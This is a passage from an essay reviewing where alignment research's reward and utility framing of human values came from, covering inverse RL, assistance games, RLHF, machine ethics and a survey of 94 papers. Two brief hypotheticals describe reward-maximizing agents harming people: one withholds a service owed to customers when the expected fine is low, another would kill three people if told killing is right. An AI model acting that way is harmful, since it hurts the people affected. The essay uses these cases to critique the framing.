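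People can read the agent's rules, and the agent doesn't need a language model to interpret them, but someone has to specify which facts are morally relevant and supply a way to detect them. In the experiments, the judge was a small program with fixed rules, so the agent learned reasons that the researcher had already written down. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. For example, a rule that requires a rescue whenever someone is in the water doesn't account for how likely the rescue is to succeed.

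Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) stay closest to the reward framing in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give each value on a named list its own reward function, so the agent has a vector of rewards. Their algorithms use demonstrations and comparisons to learn what each value means in a given setting (its "grounding") and how much weight each person gives it. They tested the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

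Labels make the result easier to inspect than an ordinary learned reward. An observer could see that Ruth gives more weight to safety than Tom does, and could question either the weight or the meaning the system has given to "safety". The method is also easy to optimize, since existing algorithms need only modest changes. However, a person's overall reward is still a weighted sum of the separate rewards, so it has the same trouble with strict priorities and fair shares as any single reward.

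Naming the values also doesn't remove the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights hard to learn. If the fastest route to Ruth's office is also the safest, she will take it whether she cares about speed, safety or both. We could learn her weights from her daily drive only if someone built a road that was faster but more dangerous.

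## Whether the framing came from theory or from the algorithms

A system that learns how much weight Ruth gives to speed and to safety can only produce weights, because its designers chose that form before they collected any data. Many alignment researchers have made similar choices, perhaps because decision theory persuaded them that a rational person has a utility function, or because they wanted to use reinforcement learning (RL), whose algorithms need a number to maximize.

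If researchers adopted the framing because of a theory, good arguments against the theory should lead them to drop the framing. If they adopted it because of the algorithms, such arguments will change little until someone offers a training method that works as well without it.

### The reasons researchers gave

| Case | Aim | Stated reason for using a reward or preferences | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
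| Inverse reinforcement learning | Find out what an animal or an expert is optimizing | A reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task | The person's mistakes, and differences between rewards that fit equally well |
| Assistance games | Build a machine that helps a person and accepts correction | A machine that is unsure of the person's reward gains by learning and deferring | Goals that change, or that the person doesn't know |
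| Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem | Test whether a machine can infer goals and mistakes together | A reward separates what people want from how they pursue it | The normative assumptions, which have to come from elsewhere |
| RLHF | Train systems on tasks that people can judge but not specify | RL needs a reward, and people can compare outputs quickly | Raters' reasons, their disagreements and how much they cared |
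| The reward hypothesis | Describe every goal in one form | One number can represent many kinds of goal | Strict priorities, many goals that depend on the past, and options that a person can't rank |
| Turner's account of reward | Explain what a reward does to a network | A reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action | What people value, which he treats as a separate question |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Train on comparisons without RL | A hidden reward explains raters' choices | The same things as RLHF |

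The reasons for the framing came from both theory and algorithms. Ng and Russell took their reasons from RL, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward that existing algorithms could use. Assistance games were a response to a worry about utility maximizers, a concept from decision theory. None of these reasons is a finding about people, such as evidence that human values have the form of a reward function.

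Researchers' stated reasons for a framing may not be what led them to it. They may pick a tool out of habit and find a justification while writing the introduction, so the history of the ideas is worth checking too.

### From Port-Royal to the rational agent

Long before computers, philosophers proposed that a sensible person weighs outcomes by their probabilities. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised anyone hoping to obtain a good or avoid an evil to consider both its size and its probability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, later argued that everything in life could be weighed.

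Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century treated value as an internal quantity, which he called utility, rather than an external one, usually money. Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a coin toss wins €600 on heads and loses €500 on tails. Someone with €1,000 should refuse it, because the product of the two possible final amounts, 1,600 × 500, is less than 1,000 × 1,000. Someone with €100,000 should accept the same bet, because the utility of gaining or losing a given sum depends on how much a person already has.

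In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from the bets they would accept. An observer could now, in principle, measure utility from choices, as researchers later tried to do with rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

The economist Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and tried to describe consumers without mentioning utility. If Nadia buys cake when she could have afforded fruit, she reveals a preference for the cake. If she later buys the fruit when she could have afforded the cake, her choices are inconsistent. This tests whether her choices are consistent but doesn't explain why she wants cake. Lambert and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's objection that choosing something differs from judging it better.

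In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility (1954), both the probabilities and the utilities belong to the individual agent. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) calls this version the de facto theory of rationality in AI and RL, and cites the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig.

Russell writes that when AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, its researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but the definition that prevailed counts a machine as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its goals. Russell calls this the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine finds the means. He traces this division to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given.

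Decision theory explains the framing well in one part of alignment research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others treated the results of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage as "coherence theorems" about any rational agent. The agents in this work had utility functions but no particular learning algorithm. Dewey rejected RL as a way to give machines human values but kept the utility functions. The needs of RL algorithms can't explain why this research used utility functions.

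Some researchers also cite the theory when they infer what people want. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a paper on computer vision and common sense, assumes that the people in a video make nearly optimal choices. It calls this assumption rational choice theory and traces models of human utility to Bentham.

For most of the other cases, the history shows only that the theory was available. Russell and Lambert and colleagues traced the history backwards from the present, so their accounts would lead to the present whether or not the theory had influenced it. They don't show that an engineer who trained a reward model in 2017 did so because of Ramsey.

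### What the algorithms need

The mathematician Richard Bellman published the equation at the centre of most RL algorithms in 1957:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

V(s) is the highest return an agent can expect from state s. It equals the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

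The equation greatly reduces computation. Suppose someone will make 30 moves between two places, choosing each time whether to stay or switch. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion. Bellman's method works backwards from the last move and evaluates two options in each of two places for each of the 30 moves, which takes 120 evaluations.

Bellman's dynamic programming saves computation because rewards add up, so the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the person got there. If Bob must give the cat exactly one large meal a day, the best dinner depends on breakfast, and the method fails unless the state includes what the cat had for breakfast. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require rewards that add up step by step. Ng and Russell, and later Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave a person a reward for each step and a discount factor, a form that reinforcement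 learning had inherited from Bellman.

Lambert and colleagues point out that Bellman's methods belonged to optimal control, the mathematics of steering physical systems, before RL existed. The word "reward" came from psychologists who studied how animals learn, and the two traditions joined in the 1960s. In an animal experiment, the trainer uses a food pellet to change the animal's behaviour, which is close to Turner's view of reward.

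According to Lambert and colleagues, RLHF then borrowed its optimizer from control, where success usually has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. Most functions that define success this way have a best solution that can be stated, but models of human preferences do not. Lambert's later textbook chapter, *The Nature of Preferences*, illustrates this with two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can prefer one, but which poem is better is not a factual question like who is president.

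Engineering seems to have shaped RLHF more than any theory of value did. Lambert and colleagues found little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature, although both methods infer a reward from what people do. They attribute this mainly to the engineering work that led to a stable method. They also observe that developers judge a reward model by how well the language model trained with it performs. This doesn't test whether the reward model represents people's values accurately.

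The evidence from RLHF is also limited. Christiano and colleagues cited Russell and Bostrom, and described their method as a special case of an assistance game. RLHF for language models also hardly needs Bellman's sums, because the reward model scores a whole answer once, at the end, with no discounting. The algorithm needs a number to set how strongly it reinforces an answer, but that number doesn't have to represent human preferences. It could be a grade for following a policy.

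Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, proposes a social explanation for the framing. In information technology, one team often specifies what a computer should do and another implements it. The specification team must deal with people whose interests conflict. Machine learning researchers treat the reward function as the whole specification, so they can work on maximizing any reward and leave the conflicts to someone else. Holtman thinks many technologists like reward learning because they hope it will automate the awkward conversations that specification requires. His evidence is his own experience of trying to interest technical experts in specification work, which most of them avoided. Interviews or a survey would be needed to show how common the motive is.

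### Can people choose the values later?

Even if researchers use rewards only because their algorithms need them, the choice may affect which values are easiest to give an agent. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. An RL agent maximizes a total over time under uncertainty, and act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever will produce the most happiness, has the same structure. He therefore expects RL agents to be easier to align with consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, than with others.

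Some theories require only that people have enough of certain goods, such as respect. In Kantian and contractualist theories, whether an action is acceptable depends on whether one could justify it by reasons of the right kind, so an agent would need to understand what a reason is. Rights are difficult in another way, because they limit what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain.

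An example adapted from Holtman shows the difficulty with rights. A company trains an RL agent to maximize profit. Withholding a service the company owes a customer saves €50, but a regulator fines the company €300 if the customer complains. If the chance of a complaint is 10%, the expected fine is €30, so the agent withholds the service. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is €150, so the agent provides it.

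If the company multiplied fines by 100 in the reward function, the customer who complains one time in ten would get the service, but someone who complains one time in a thousand still would not, because the expected penalty would be only €30. Holtman suggests using an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules, to remove every illegal action before the agent compares profits. The law would then limit the agent's choices instead of only adding an expected fine. Someone has to write the rules, though, and Gabriel notes that constrained RL methods need their constraints fully specified in advance and tend to satisfy them only approximately.

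Gabriel cautiously concludes that the methods used to build agents may influence which values people can encode in them. Skalse and Abate later proved that a single Markov reward generally cannot put one objective strictly before another, which supports his conclusion for rewards of that kind.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral concepts fit the parts of an RL system and reach a mixed verdict. A reward resembles goodness in some respect, but a single reward covers only one respect, and ordinary choices are good and bad in several at once. Smoking, for example, gives pleasure but damages health. They also doubt that moral reasons, such as a promise or a danger, are numbers that one can always add up.

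However, they find that much moral vocabulary does apply. If a reward function represents morality, an action is right when the best policy includes it. Vector rewards also help, because they can represent several values separately. They discuss a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which an agent maximizes the reward for its most important value, then the next, and so on. But this ranking is fixed, while the importance of a value can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might outweigh someone's welfare.

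Gabriel's doubt is therefore stronger for agents with a single reward than for RL in general. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever a moral theory requires would not resolve the doubt, since the designer would already need to know what the theory requires in every case.

### Machine ethics as a comparison

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose behaviour is morally acceptable, is a useful comparison because it began with moral philosophy. Knoks and Slavkovik write that logic-based methods dominated the field and that researchers tried to program utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics.

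Some of these systems applied rules and others reasoned about duties, but neither approach needed a reward function. Gabriel cites a rule-based proposal from 2009 by Arkin and colleagues for an "ethical governor", a component that checks whether a machine's final outputs are consistent with moral constraints. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's MedEthEx advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It considered the duties to do good, to avoid harm and to respect the patient's autonomy, and resolved conflicts between them with a rule derived from cases on which ethicists agreed.

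Knoks and Slavkovik say that researchers have recently turned to RL and sidelined this philosophical literature. In their reconstruction, these researchers reason that moral good and evil are further goals and that a designer can express any goal as a reward, so standard RL can train a moral agent. Knoks and Slavkovik call this reasoning sensible but very general, and say the criteria for counting an agent's behaviour as moral are not always clear.

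Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of Noothigattu and colleagues' work on the video game *Pac-Man*. The researchers demonstrated play in which Pac-Man eats no ghosts, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from it. They trained one policy on this reward and another on the game's points, and a further algorithm chose between the two policies at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred reward mixes points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, so nothing in the system represents morality separately.

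In another example, by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is right and 3 for killing if killing is right. If both are equally likely and a wrong guess earns nothing, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking a companion first 2. The agent asks, which looks sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that it asks because asking raises the expected reward, and that it will kill the three people if the companion says killing is right.

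Machine ethics had moral theories before it had RL, and its researchers began to represent morality as a reward when they took up RL. This suggests that the framing came from the algorithms. But two other factors could also explain the change. RL brought with it the idea of a rational agent, and hand-written rules worked poorly in situations their authors hadn't foreseen. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the trend without measuring it. They also describe a drawback. A person who serves vegan lunch can explain that it seemed the right thing to do, while the only explanation for an RL agent's choice is that it maximized the reward.

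### A survey of 94 papers

In a survey published in August 2026, Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common the framing is. Of the 94 papers they surveyed, 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. They also found that 90% treated values as measurable and 91% didn't name a specific group of people whose values an AI should follow. They conclude that alignment researchers take their beliefs about values from economics, usually without saying so.

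The sample makes it hard to draw that conclusion for the whole field. Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited their four starting papers, one by Christiano and colleagues, one by Ouyang and colleagues and two by Anthropic researchers. They sorted the papers by number of citations and kept those that dealt seriously with human values. Work that used hand-written rules and never cited RLHF could not enter the sample. The researchers say that utility maximization is inherent to RLHF, so the 87% is unsurprising. It doesn't show whether an author believes in expected utility or just ran the usual training method.

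Two of the researchers rated each paper. They report about 85% agreement overall, but the 15 figures they list range from 51% to 89% and average about 70%. The raters agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, 84% on utility maximization and 75% on whether it defined values.

Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two raters who each answered "yes" to 87% of papers at random would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for preferences, 0.37 for utility maximization and 0.22 for defining values. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers are the same, and a measure designed for that situation gave 0.71, 0.69 and 0.50. The ratings for preferences and utility are therefore reliable enough to show that most of these papers share the framing,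 but the 79% figure is less certain. Raters disagreed so often about whether accounts of values were thick or thin that we can learn little from the finding that 66% were thin.

If the 79% figure is roughly right, it suggests that most authors did not start from a theory of value, since people who start from one usually say so. Smart and colleagues see the omission as a sign that the authors had absorbed an economic theory without noticing. Their ratings cover only what the papers contain, and would be the same under either explanation.

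### A shared mathematics

Theory and algorithms may partly overlap as sources of the framing. Russell observes that control theorists minimize costs, operations researchers maximize rewards, statisticians minimize expected losses and economists maximize utility. Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward. He also says that the study of algorithms for making a series of decisions under uncertainty began in economics and operations research. On this view, decision theory defines what to maximize, the algorithms are methods for maximizing it, and researchers who learned either one learned much of the other.

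The history of inverse reinforcement learning supports the view that the framing came from the algorithms. Kalman and the economists of the 1970s reached the problem long before Ng and Russell, and Kalman didn't need a theory of human values to do so, because his controllers had no values.

People can use the same formula to make very different claims. An engineer chooses a cost function to control a motor, while an economist attributes a utility function to a person. Lambert and colleagues make a related distinction between assumptions, which an academic literature states openly, and presumptions, which are common practice. One assumption, which they associate with Bentham and Ramsey, is that people can measure any preference, while a presumption of RLHF is that comparisons between pairs of answers can serve as a basis for human values. An engineer who adopts a reward function for practical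 reasons can end up treating it as a description of a person, because the equations are the same.

The differences between decision theory and reinforcement learning show in the methods. Dewey's value learner scored whole histories, as decision theory allows. Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games add up discounted rewards, as Bellman's equation requires, but they also model the person as a more or less rational agent. RLHF for language models gives each whole answer one score and fits the scores with Bradley and Terry's formula from the statistics of comparisons, so little of its form comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern or from Bellman.

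Better evidence would come from cases where one influence changes and the other stays the same. If the algorithms are responsible, the framing should fade when a method doesn't need it. Results so far are mixed, since DPO removed RL but kept an implicit reward, while the first stage of Constitutional AI trains on rewritten answers without scoring them. If theory is responsible, people who reject the theory should stop using rewards. Ouyang and colleagues denied that their model captured human values in any broad sense but still trained a reward model, which favours the algorithmic explanation. If the shared mathematics is responsible, the framing should persist after either change, and researchers in fields with little contact should keep arriving at it independently.

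A better survey could also help if it chose papers by topic, included work that uses no RL, and recorded what each paper cites when it introduces a reward or utility function. Utility functions in papers without RL would suggest that the framing came from theory, while rewards that appear only alongside RL, with no reference to decision theory, would suggest that it came from the algorithms. If papers in both groups cite control theory and economics together, that would fit a common origin. Citations can't show which alternatives the researchers considered and rejected, but someone could ask them, since many are still working.
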